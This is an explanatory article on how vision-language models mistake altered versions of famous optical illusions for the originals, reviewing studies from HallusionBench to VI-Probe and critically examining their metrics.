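# Vision-Language Models That Report Illusions in Images That Contain None

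## Illusions, altered illusions and how a model answers a question about an image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this when a user uploads a picture. Researchers at first showed such models optical illusions to find out whether they make the same mistakes as people. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) built one of the early test sets in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*. Researchers later found a different error in pictures that resemble a famous illusion but in which everything is just as it looks. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) found that three leading models of the time treated most such pictures as illusions.

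One example is the Ebbinghaus figure, named after the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. It has two equal circles side by side, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. The circle among the small ones looks bigger. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2024) tested the illusion on Parkinson's patients in *Susceptibility to geometrical visual illusions in Parkinson’s disorder*. Their central circles were 100 pixels across, and each was surrounded by eight others. The small surrounding circles were 50 pixels across and the large ones 125. To measure the illusion, they had participants resize one central circle with the arrow keys until the two seemed equal.

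When the small ring is on the left, a person will say that the left circle looks bigger. The two circles are the same size, but the person can be sure of this only by measuring them or by having seen the figure before.

If the left circle is enlarged to 140 pixels and its ring is moved outwards to make room, with nothing else changed, the picture still resembles the Ebbinghaus figure. But the left circle now looks bigger because it is, at 40 per cent wider than the right one and almost twice the area. If both rings are then erased, two circles of 140 and 100 pixels remain, and the left one is still bigger. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) showed 52 participants images of all these kinds, drawn from 15 illusions. For every altered figure and every figure without rings, the most frequent answer was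 the intended one.

A model that matches a picture to the Ebbinghaus illusion without comparing the two circles can only report that they are the same size and that the one among the small circles looks bigger, because that is what generally holds of the illusion. Both statements are correct for the original figure, and the model may even seem to see through an illusion that fools people. In the altered figure the circles differ in size, so the first statement is false.

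| Image | Central circles (left, right) | Which looks bigger to a person? | Which is bigger? | "Which is bigger?", answered from recognition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 100 and 100 pixels, with rings | left | neither | neither |
| Altered illusion | 140 and 100 pixels, with rings | left | left | neither |
| Control image | 140 and 100 pixels, no rings | left | left | no famous figure to go by |

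TechRadar's *If ChatGPT can be fooled by this simple optical illusion* quotes a reply to an altered Ebbinghaus picture: "Neither orange circle is bigger — they are exactly the same size." The journalist guesses that a reverse image search is to blame, but a model can give this answer without a search, because it can learn in training to associate the illusion with equal circles.

### Terms

Zhang and colleagues cite Day's 1984 definition, in which an illusion is a regular and persistent discrepancy between how things physically are and how a person experiences them. The discrepancy here is persistent in that the left circle still looks bigger after the viewer has measured it. The parts of a figure that cause the false appearance, here the two rings, are called its inducers.

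Shinozaki and colleagues distinguish a figure's actual features, which can be measured, from its apparent features, which are how it looks. The two match in most pictures but differ in the original Ebbinghaus figure, where the left circle is the same size as the right one but looks bigger. A question that doesn't specify which kind of feature it is about has two defensible answers, so the researchers' prompts state whether the model should report how the figure is or how it appears.

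An altered illusion looks like a known illusion and usually keeps its inducers, but its appearance matches the facts. Ullman calls such images "illusion-illusions", and Shinozaki and colleagues call them fake illusions. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word "perturbed" and make the change in graded steps, from slight to obvious.

A control image is the same figure without its inducers. It helps rule out a simpler explanation of the error, because a model that calls any two circles equal would fail on the altered illusion without having recognised anything. Some of the controls in Watanabe (2026), *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, are quite demanding, with a real difference of only 10 per cent, which in the example would mean circles of 110 and 100 pixels.

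"Apparent" always means apparent to a human viewer. Ullman leaves aside whether a model has any experience of how things look, and the tests do not depend on this because they score the text that a model produces.

### From pixels to a word

A model first cuts a picture into small squares, called patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. If the example fills an image of that size, the 140-pixel circle is ten patches wide and the 100-pixel circle about seven.

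The vision encoder, a neural network with about 417 million parameters in Gemma 3, turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers pass information between patches across the grid, so the vector for a patch on the rim of the left circle can also reflect the ring around it.

Gemma 3 then averages the vectors in four-by-four blocks, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. The two central circles are now 2.5 and 1.8 tokens across, so their diameters differ by less than one token. The rest of the model can no longer measure a diameter by counting squares, but the difference may still be preserved, because each vector has enough entries to record where an edge runs within its square.

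Other models compress less. Qwen3-VL, an open model family, merges only a two-by-two block of vectors into each token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, which gives fine visual detail a second path to it.

After the encoder comes a projection, a small network that converts the visual vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in three lines, for an image x, a question q and an answer a:

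- V = E(x): the encoder E turns the image into patch vectors.
- Z = P(V): the projection P turns these into vectors of the language model's format.
- p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)]): the language model f receives the projected patches and the embedded words of the question as one sequence, and assigns a probability to each answer.

The language model, or decoder, processes the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings", or words. In the largest system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projection 50 million and the decoder 743 billion. The decoder's developers had trained it on text alone, and Lee and colleagues left its weights unchanged. For most current models, by contrast, developers go on to train the encoder and decoder together on images and text.

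*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens inside small text-only models. The decoders of vision-language models share their basic design. Each position in the sequence, whether it holds a patch or a word, has a running state called the residual stream, which starts as the vector that entered the decoder. Each layer reads this state and adds its output to it, so at any depth the state equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays in the state unless a later layer cancels it.

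Most of a layer's computation happens within single positions. Each layer also has many attention heads, the only parts that move information from one position to another. For each position i, a head computes weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one and determine how much it takes from each position j. It then multiplies each state xⱼ by a matrix V, which selects what to copy, and forms the weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ. A final matrix converts this sum into the vector that the head adds to the state at i.

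The model forms its answer at the last position of the sequence, after the final word of the question. Any information the encoder captures about the left circle is initially in the image tokens, perhaps hundreds of positions earlier. It can affect the answer only if attention heads move it to the last position, either directly or through other positions. The same is true of information about the picture's resemblance to an Ebbinghaus figure.

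The model finally compares the state at the last position with a stored vector for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which gives each one a score. Because the state is a sum, each score is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues set aside. The lead of "same" over "left" is therefore the total of many positive and negative contributions. In an invented example, the contributions that depend on having recognised the figure add 3 to that lead, and those that depend on the two diameters subtract 2. "Same" is still ahead by 1, which the standard conversion into probabilities turns into roughly 73 per cent against 27. The model answers "same" even though the difference in size reached the last position and reduced the lead. Real contributions are harder to separate because later layers operate on the output of earlier ones.

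The software that runs the model picks the most probable word, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next word. A model that reasons in text before it answers generates its reasoning the same way. If "this is the Ebbinghaus illusion" appears early in the reasoning, it becomes part of the input for every word after it.

### Where a prior comes from

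A prior is what a model has learned is usually true of a kind of image, before it processes a particular one. The prior answer fits the familiar original but is wrong for the altered image. For the circles of 140 and 100 pixels, the prior answer is "the same size".

Models get their answers about famous illusions from the training data, where, as Watanabe points out, the figures appear "together with their explanations". A web page or textbook that prints the Ebbinghaus figure will nearly always add that the central circles are equal, despite appearances. Training rewards a model for predicting the text that accompanies a picture, and for this picture it can safely predict "the same size" without comparing the circles. Versions with unequal circles are so rare that ignoring the diameters would add very little to the model's training error.

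The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training material in which such associations can form: image-caption pairs from the web, web pages that mix text and pictures, and books with their figures kept next to the text. The model's developers sampled well-known things more heavily than obscure ones. They also used an earlier model to rewrite the captions in more detail, and that model's assumptions about familiar subjects may have passed into the new captions.

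Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that language models learn visual facts from text alone, such as that a chicken has two legs or that the United States flag has 50 stars. Developers build vision-language models either by attaching an encoder to a language model already trained on text, or by training on text and images together from the start. Vo and colleagues expect the facts to carry over in both cases. To test whether these facts influence a model's answers, they use counterfactual images, which show a familiar subject with one well-known feature changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes.

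The two examples differ in how much the image contributes to the mistake. Lee and colleagues use "prior" for the language model's answer to the question without the image. For a question about how many legs a dog has, the prior is already "four". "Which circle is bigger?" has no obvious answer without an image, and nothing in its wording suggests that the circles are equal. That expectation arises only after the model recognises the figure, so the image triggers the same expectation that it contradicts, and a model that missed the resemblance would not make this error.

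Priors are useful most of the time. Nearly every dog in a photograph has four legs, even if a sofa hides one, so a model that counted only visible legs would often be wrong. With the original illusions, however, a researcher cannot tell whether a model relied on the prior or the picture, because both lead to the same answer. If a model replies that the left circle looks bigger, the rings may have affected its processing somewhat as they affect human vision, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated what people report about it. The prior and the picture lead to different answers only when the picture has changed and the prior has not.

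Sun and colleagues describe a choice between perceiving and recalling when the image conflicts with the model's prior, but the answer can go wrong at several points between the pixels and the output. The encoder may lose the 40-pixel difference between the circles. The image tokens may hold the difference, but with no attention head moving it to the position where the answer forms. Or the difference may reach that position and be outweighed by contributions from recognising the figure. In each case the model answers that the circles are the same size, so the answer alone does not show which failure occurred.

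## The first experiments with altered illusions

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested vision-language models on altered illusions, using them as controls in *HallusionBench*, a benchmark mostly about other subjects. They wanted to find out how often a model answers from stored knowledge when the image contradicts it. They wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps, posters and famous illusions. They took 165 of the images from the internet and made the other 181 by editing, usually so that the correct answer changed. The illusion section has 72 questions about original figures and 72 about edited ones.

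Guan and colleagues asked a model the same question about an original image and its edited version, and used both answers to classify the model's errors. If the model was right about the original and repeated its answer for the edited version, they attributed the error to stored knowledge. If it was wrong about the original, they attributed the error to misreading the image. By this method, stored knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the errors that GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, made across the whole benchmark. Misreading accounted for about 46 per cent, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

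Some of GPT-4V's answers about the illusions look very much like recitation. One picture was a Hermann grid, in which people see faint grey spots where the white lines cross, although none are drawn there. GPT-4V correctly reported that there were no grey points. Guan and colleagues then drew real grey points at the crossings. GPT-4V still denied that there were any, named the illusion, and explained that people see ghostly blobs that disappear when they look straight at them. LLaVA-1.5, a smaller open model, reported grey points in both pictures, which suggests that its correct answer about the edited one was luck.

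GPT-4V also called two orange circles the same size after the researchers had enlarged one, and two yellow lines the same length after they had lengthened one. In a fourth example, Guan and colleagues took a figure in which a vertical and a horizontal line of equal length look unequal, shortened the vertical line, and asked whether the two were the same length. GPT-4V correctly answered "No" but then said that the vertical line appeared longer. The vertical line does look longer to people in the original figure, but in the edited one it was shorter.

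A repeated answer does not prove recall, because a model that cannot detect that one circle is larger would also answer "the same size" both times. Control images would help rule this out, but the pairs in *HallusionBench* include none. Ullman also points out that a low score on illusions does not show whether the model failed on the originals or on the edited versions.

Some of the questions were also leading. One included the claim that the image "shows the famous Chubb illusion" and asked whether the central areas of two fields were identical, although one centre was larger in the edited version. GPT-4V said they were identical, partly because of the question's wording. But it made the same mistake on the questions about the orange circles and the yellow lines, which mentioned no illusion.

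### Ten illusions, altered and plain

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made the altered figures the object of the experiment and added the missing controls. The experiment, from December 2024, used ten illusions. Five of them concern size, length, straightness or brightness:

- the Ebbinghaus circles;
- the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal;
- the café wall, in which straight lines over a checkerboard pattern look bent;
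- the checker shadow, in which two equally bright squares look different because one lies in the shadow of a cylinder;
- the Cornsweet edge, where a gradient between two equal blocks makes one look brighter.

The others were a grid with phantom grey spots, circles of the same colour that seem to differ in colour, the Kanizsa triangle (fragments that suggest a triangle that isn't drawn), the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and an elephant whose legs are impossible to count.

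For each illusion, Ullman drew a version that no longer contained it. The two Müller-Lyer lines had very different lengths, the grid had real grey spots, and the duck and the elephant were ordinary animals. Every illusion except the elephant also had a control, a simpler picture shown with the same question. The control for "How many triangles are in this image?" was a single plain triangle.

The questions were short and did not mention illusions or appearances. For the Ebbinghaus figure, Ullman asked, "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" This wording presupposes that one circle is bigger, so if it biases a model at all, it does so towards the right answer for the altered figure. A model that still replies "they are the same size" contradicts both the question's premise and the picture.

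Ullman gave each answer a 1 if it resembled what a person would say and a 0 if it did not, rather than scoring accuracy, because such a question has two defensible answers for an original illusion. For an original, a model scored 1 by reporting the false appearance or by explaining that the figure was an illusion. For an altered figure or a control, it scored 1 only by reporting what was there. The sentence "the red circle looks bigger, but they are the same size" scores 1 for the original Ebbinghaus figure and 0 for the altered one. Ullman calls the scheme lenient, and it is most lenient on the originals, where a memorised explanation scores 1.

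Before giving the results, Ullman set out four patterns of scores, as points of comparison and not as predictions:

| How the model answers | Illusions | Altered illusions | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people do | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports an illusion whenever the figure resembles one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports the measurable facts and is never fooled | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the same answer whatever the picture | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

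A model that is never fooled scores 0 on the originals because its answers differ from a person's, although in some respects it would see better than people do. The scores of one half in the last row are averages over many figures. A model that always picks the blue line scores 1 on all three Müller-Lyer pictures, and one that always picks the red line scores 0 on all three, so constant answers average about one half.

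None of the eight models matched people. The three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini, did well on the originals but reported most of the altered illusions as illusions. The other five (miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5) made this mistake less often. Ullman warns against crediting them with better vision, because they also did badly on the originals and controls. Their scores were closest to those of a model that gives the same answer for every picture.

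These scores come from older models, and researchers have since tested much later ones. In October 2026, Watanabe showed new drawings of 25 illusions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using image processing and special prompts, reached 90.48 per cent accuracy on a competition's 630 images.

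In a second round, Ullman put the words "In the following visual illusion" in front of every question. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini reported all or nearly all of the altered figures as illusions, and their scores on the controls also fell sharply. The weaker models' results hardly changed.

The second round is poor evidence about vision because the added words are false. A person told that a picture is an illusion may also suspect a trick and answer accordingly, and a model that accepts a user's statement is not necessarily failing to process the picture. The second round measures how much a false description can change a model's answers, and the three strongest models' answers changed a lot. The first round doesn't have this problem, since its questions didn't say the pictures were illusions, and the same three models still failed on most of the altered figures. It also seems significant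 that the phrase affected only the models that had recognised illusions in the first place, since they had learned what people say about illusions and the phrase could prompt them to repeat it.

The weaker models simply got many of Ullman's controls wrong. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini got some wrong by describing them as illusions, although Ullman had not designed them to resemble any. This happened with plain horizontal lines ("crooked or straight?"), two blocks of different brightness, and two squares marked A and B.

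These failures spoil the controls as a test of basic ability, but they are also evidence against the simplest explanation of the error, that the models just call any two things equal. That alone would not lead a model to mention an illusion, and these models did mention one. For the squares, the wording of the question may have contributed. Asking which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B, is close to how people usually present the checker shadow, and a model could associate those words with the answer "they are the same" whatever the picture contains. Ullman concluded that the controls had turned out to be altered illusions too, and that nobody yet knew how far a picture could differ from the famous figure and still trigger the response.

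Ullman attributes the errors to a rather shallow match between the picture and similar ones in the training data, and compares them with a weakness of language models on text. In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can take only two more items at a time. Many models give the usual series of crossings even when the boat can take three more items and one crossing is enough. On this view, a model that describes an original illusion just as a person would may also be matching it to similar pictures.

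Ullman scored all the answers alone and tested no human participants. The first weakness is less serious. The differences in the altered figures were large, so a reply that a long line and a short one are equal leaves little to interpret, and Ullman published the pictures, answers and scores for others to check. The second is more serious because the claim that people score 1 throughout is an assumption. Ullman concedes that someone who has seen the checker shadow before might glance at the altered version and say that the two squares are equally bright. That person would feel misled after looking more closely, but their answer would still count as a mistake in an experiment that records first answers.

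A month later, *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included 19 "trap illusions", edited versions of classic figures, in a collection of 1,051 images. GPT-4o judged 76.5 per cent of true-or-false statements correctly for the classic illusions and 50.0 per cent for the traps, no better than guessing. Two human evaluators scored 100 per cent on the traps, but they worked through only a proportional sample of 200 images, according to *IllusionBench*, a shorter version of the paper. A sample of that size contains about four traps.

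Five of the open models in this test scored 52.6 per cent on the traps, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, but four of them scored only between 43 and 46 per cent over the whole collection. Since 57 per cent of the statements were false, a model would get 43 per cent by answering "true" every time. These four models seem to have done nearly that, giving the kind of constant answers that Ullman had warned about.

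### Separate questions about fact and appearance

Shinozaki and colleagues criticised Ullman's study for using a single scorer and having no human data, and designed their own to avoid both problems. They gave each model a fixed list of answers, such as "left bigger", "right bigger" or "both the same size", so that a computer could score the responses. They also asked people the same questions.

Their dataset, FILM, contains only flat geometric figures, which avoids an ambiguity in illusions set in photographs or perspective drawings. If three cars on a receding road cover equal areas of the picture, the farthest one looks largest. The answer "all the same size" is then right about the picture but wrong about the cars, because a distant car that covers the same area must be bigger. In a flat figure, the question can only be about the shapes themselves.

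Shinozaki and colleagues drew two slightly different versions of each of 15 illusions, then made an altered version of each drawing and a control for every original and altered figure. They dropped the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines should make two equal lines look unequal, because only 28.9 per cent of their participants saw a difference. That left 112 images of 14 illusions: 28 originals, 28 altered versions and 56 controls. The set includes the Ebbinghaus, Müller-Lyer and café wall illusions, as well as less famous ones such as the Jastrow, Orbison and Sander illusions. The group lists them in an earlier paper in Japanese, 篠崎, 土井 and colleagues (2025), *大規模視覚言語モデルは錯視を理解しているか* ("Do large vision-language models understand illusions?").

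Each image came with two questions. "Which red circle is bigger?" was about the actual sizes, and "Which red circle appears bigger?" was about the apparent ones. A pair of answers counted as fully correct only if both were right. This is a stricter standard than Ullman's, since for an original illusion the model has to report both the false appearance and what is actually true.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT. The LLaVA models got both questions right for at most 2 of the 28 originals when they had no worked example to follow, so the researchers took only the other two further. For the altered figures, they counted just those whose originals the model had got fully right. The percentages convert to these counts:

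| Both questions right | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illusions | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 62.5% |
| Controls for the originals | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 100% |
| Altered versions of the illusions the model got right | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 0 of 17 (0.0%) | 100% |
| Controls for those altered versions | 11 of 21 (52.4%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) | 100% |

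On the original figures, GPT-4o did better than people, who often misjudged the actual features, especially colours. On the altered figures, people did better. In nearly all the errors, the model correctly said that the left circle appeared bigger but wrongly said that both were really the same size. GPT-4o did this for 17 of its 21 figures and Claude 3.5 for 16 of its 17. A model that picked at random from three options would produce this combination about two times in nine.

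The samples are small, and the figures in them are not independent. The two versions of each illusion differ only in details such as angle or colour, so the 21 figures may represent as few as 11 illusions. Even if all the figures were independent, 3 correct out of 21 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 36 per cent, and 0 out of 17 with a rate of up to about 20 per cent. At the top of these ranges, the models would still fail on most altered figures. The human score of 100 per cent also calls for caution, because it reflects only the most frequent answer to each question. Shinozaki and colleagues did not ask whether the participants already knew the illusions.

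Counting only the figures whose originals a model had got right could exaggerate the failure. The factually correct answer for most of those originals was "the same", so the selection favours items on which the model tends to say "the same". The earlier paper provides a check, giving 17.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 7.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 on altered figures. 篠崎 and colleagues describe the same selection there, but these percentages cannot come from 21 and 17 figures. They fit 5 and 2 out of all 28. If so, the selection made little difference.

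The prompting method did not matter much either. Shinozaki and colleagues repeated the test with one worked example in the prompt, and again with instructions for a series of self-checks. On the altered figures, GPT-4o did best with the self-checks, scoring 3 of 14, and Claude 3.5 did best with the example, scoring 2 of 18.

The two models performed differently on the controls, which leave out the inducers. GPT-4o got 11 of the 21 unequal figures right without the inducers and only 3 with them. Something about the familiar inducers therefore made it less accurate, as one would expect if it was recognising the illusion. But it also failed on 10 of the 21 figures without inducers, so the inducers can account for less than half of its 18 failures with them.

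Claude 3.5 failed almost as often on the plain figures as on the altered ones, so its errors did not depend on the inducers. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that it may have trouble with abstract shapes that are rare in its training data, or a bias towards calling figures the same. Neither idea fully explains its answers on the plain figures. It answered the question about appearance correctly for all 17, but when the researchers asked about the actual features, it answered that the two were equal for 15 of the 17. The correct answers indicate that it had detected the difference, and a general bias towards "the same" should have affected both questions.

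A likely reason is the wording of the prompt for actual features, which told the model to guess what the figure is really like, "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you". A reader may infer that the figure is not as it appears, because otherwise the phrase would be pointless. This inference is correct for an original illusion and helps the model, but for a plain drawing of a large circle and a small one, it leads to the answer that Claude 3.5 gave.

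The controls for the originals show a smaller sign of the same thing. The two shapes in these images were equal and nothing made them look different, yet GPT-4o said they were equal but appeared different in 5 of the 28 controls, and Claude 3.5 said so in 7. The two questions contrast fact with appearance, so a model may report a difference between them simply because the prompts suggest one. It may also have mistaken the bare shapes for a famous figure, as Ullman's models did with some controls. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

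People's most frequent answers to the same prompts were still right, but that does not show how much the hint misled the models. Ullman's first round is better evidence because its questions did not mention appearances. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, still reported most of the altered figures as illusions, so the hint cannot be the whole cause, at least for that model. The evidence is weaker for Claude because Ullman tested Claude 3, while Shinozaki and colleagues tested a later version.

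Shinozaki and colleagues collected human answers and scored responses automatically, but their prompt was suggestive. Ullman asked neutral questions but did not test any human participants. At least four illusions appear in both sets, and the human results for FILM make it plausible that people would have had no trouble with Ullman's versions either. But neither study asked both models and people a neutral question about the same altered figures, and neither varied the size of the change in steps, as Sun and colleagues later did.

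## Telling recall apart from weak vision

A model that reports circles of 140 and 100 pixels as the same size may be repeating what it learned about the Ebbinghaus figure, or it may be unable to detect the difference. Control images without the rings help distinguish these explanations, but Ullman had only a small set of them, as did Shinozaki and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues used thousands of images in a test called VI-Probe and varied the size of the alteration in ten steps. They tested 15 models from 2025: three sizes of GPT-5, three Claude models, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven models from the Qwen family.

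### Four kinds of image and two opposite questions

VI-Probe covers 27 illusions, of which 11 concern size or length, 7 colour or brightness, and 9 orientation, such as whether lines are straight or parallel. Some are closely related; the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures, for example, each appear in two forms.

For each illusion in *VI Probe* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues made several originals by varying features that don't matter, such as the colours in a size illusion. They altered each original at ten strengths, then removed the inducers from every picture to make the controls. The published data set has 290 originals and 2,900 altered images, with a control for each. Further versions add visual hints and special prompts to study what makes a model answer from the image.

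For the Ebbinghaus illusion, a model therefore gets equal circles with rings, unequal circles with rings, and both pairs again without rings. The test needs equal circles because a model that called every pair different would do very well on the unequal ones without comparing their sizes.

Each image comes with two opposite questions, such as "Are the lines the same length?" and "Are the lines different in length?" The model writes out its reasoning and then answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. For 25 of the 27 illusions, the correct answer to the basic question about the original is "yes", so a model that tends to agree would get most of these questions right. Asking the opposite question reveals this tendency, because such a model would also answer "yes" to it and contradict itself.

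### Consistency, accuracy and the illusion multiplier

Let aᶠ be the model's answer to the basic question and aʳ its answer to the reversed one, with yᶠ and yʳ as the correct answers. Sun and colleagues define two measures:

- Polarity-flip consistency (PFC) is the share of images for which aʳ = 1 − aᶠ, which means that the two answers agree with each other.
- Polarity-flip accuracy (PFA) is the share of images for which aᶠ = yᶠ and aʳ = yʳ, which means that both answers are correct.

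The two questions are opposites, so consistent answers are either both right or both wrong. Across VI-Probe, GPT-5 got both answers right for 61.24 per cent of images and both wrong for 31.08 per cent. Its answers contradicted each other for the remaining 7.68 per cent. The answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model, contradicted each other for 46.82 per cent of images, for instance when both were "no".

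All the accuracies below are polarity-flip accuracies. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would score 25 per cent, not 50.

The illusion multiplier, R, compares how far accuracy falls between original and altered images when the inducers are present with how far it falls when they are absent:

R = |A(original) − A(altered)| ÷ (|A(original control) − A(altered control)| + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72 to 4.45 per cent on the illusions, a drop of 87.27 points, and from 96.55 to 52.24 per cent on the controls, a drop of 44.31. R is therefore 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97, so the alteration lowered GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much with the inducers as without them.

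| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

### Three diagnoses

From these numbers, Sun and colleagues conclude that different models give the prior answer for different reasons. They attribute the errors of GPT-5, whose R is well above 1, to memory override. It can often detect the change in a plain figure, but it gives the remembered answer once the inducers are there. They place Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.30) and GPT-5 Mini (1.24) in the same group. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both at 1.01, they propose that perception and memory compete and neither fully dominates. They attribute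 the errors of the Qwen models, all below 1, to weak vision.

The raw accuracies partly support this. GPT-5 recognised a real difference in 52 per cent of the altered controls but in only 4 per cent of the same figures with inducers, a gap that weak vision alone cannot explain. By contrast, three of the four Qwen2.5 models called most pairs equal whether or not a famous figure was present. They got at least 84 per cent of the original controls right, but only 19 to 24 per cent of the altered ones.

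R itself is a less reliable guide because it compares the two drops in accuracy without showing how large they are. The inducers lowered Opus 4.1's accuracy by 21 points on the originals and by nearly 22 on the altered images, yet its R is close to 1, which could be misread as no effect.

A low R is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues interpret it as weak vision in the Qwen models, but they interpret Claude Haiku 4.5's R of 0.23 the opposite way and call its processing "perception-first". They also place models with similar scores in different groups. They class Qwen3-VL-32B, with an R of 0.96, as limited by its vision, and Opus 4.1, with an R of 1.01, as having a conflict between vision and memory.

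The evidence from Qwen2.5-VL-3B is weaker still. Sun and colleagues describe its losses on illusions and controls as nearly identical, but they are 8.34 and 63.76 points, which makes R 0.13 rather than 1. The model also contradicts itself on almost half of all images, so it may be failing to understand the questions, in which case its scores are weak evidence about its vision. Sun and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about visual reasoning from models that contradict themselves this often.

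### What a model would score if it ignored the alteration

This calculation uses accuracies published by Sun and colleagues but is not theirs. It starts with a hypothetical model that recognises illusion figures but does not detect alterations to them. The model consistently answers "same" for 90 per cent of such pictures and "different" for 6 per cent, and gives contradictory answers for the other 4 per cent. It scores 90 per cent on the originals, where "same" is correct, and 6 per cent on the altered images, where "different" is correct.

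Another model might ignore the alteration just as completely but answer "same" for 50 per cent of the pictures and "different" for 46, and so score 50 and 46 per cent. If the accuracy of both models drops by 40 points on the controls, R is 84/40 = 2.1 for the model that prefers "same" and 4/40 = 0.1 for the other. By Sun and colleagues' reading, memory overrides vision in the model that prefers "same" but not in the other. Yet neither model uses the part of the picture that matters, and they differ only in how strongly they favour one answer.

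Each invented model's two accuracies add up to 96, which is also the percentage of pictures on which it is consistent. If a model answers original and altered illusions the same way, its two accuracies always add up to its polarity-flip consistency on those images, which cannot exceed 100.

For 11 of the 15 real models, the two accuracies on illusions add up to between 93.5 and 96.9. The other four, all Qwen2.5 models, have sums from 36.5 to 85.0. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 have nearly equal sums, 96.17 and 96.18, although their R values are 1.97 and 0.23. Sun and colleagues noticed that the averages of the two accuracies cluster just below 50 per cent and took this as a reason not to rely on averages, since they hide large differences between models. But the clustering is also informative, because we would expect it if the alteration had little effect on the answers.

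On the controls, the same 11 models have sums between 113.5 and 148.8. A model can score above 100 only if it answers differently for equal and unequal figures, so all 11 can detect at least some of the alterations. GPT-5 reaches 148.8 and Haiku 4.5 145.3, but both largely lose that advantage when the inducers are present.

R may therefore partly measure which answer a model favours. It can exceed 1 in a model that does better on the altered images, because the formula does not account for the direction of the difference. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, an older model, on the size illusions, where it scored 19.83 per cent on the originals and 66.94 per cent on the altered images, with an R of 1.15.

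### Is Claude Haiku 4.5 looking at the picture?

Haiku 4.5 scored 50.66 per cent on altered illusions, the best result of the 15 models, and 45.52 per cent on the originals. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies more on the image than on memory. But a model that answered "same" about as often as "different", whether or not the image had been altered, would get nearly the same scores.

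The sum does not prove indifference, however, because contradictory answers pull it down. A model could respond to some alterations, contradict itself on other images, and still end up near 96. The exact relation is:

shift = A(original) + A(altered) − C

C is the model's polarity-flip consistency on illusion images, averaged over originals and altered versions. When the figure is altered, a model should give fewer consistent "same" answers and more consistent "different" ones. The shift is the average of these two changes. For both invented models, the shift is 96 − 96 = 0.

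Sun and colleagues do not report C for the illusions alone, and their overall figures disagree. They give GPT-5's consistency as 92.32 per cent in one place and 82.51 per cent in another. They say the lower figure leaves out the pictures with visual hints, but this cannot explain the gap, because GPT-5 would have to be more than 100 per cent consistent on the hinted pictures. That is true whether one gives equal weight to each kind of image or to each individual image.

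This hardly matters for GPT-5, which consistently answered "different" for only 4.45 per cent of the altered illusions. The alteration cannot have led it to the right answer more often than that.

For Haiku 4.5, the two consistency values, about 87 and 69 per cent, lead to different conclusions. If its consistency on illusions is near 87 per cent, the alteration shifted its answers by about 9 points. If it is near 69 per cent, the shift was about 28 points. On the controls, the shift was at least 45 points whatever the consistency. Haiku 4.5 may therefore respond to altered illusions more than GPT-5 does, but its nearly equal accuracies are not evidence of this. The inducers probably greatly reduce the sensitivity it shows on plain figures.

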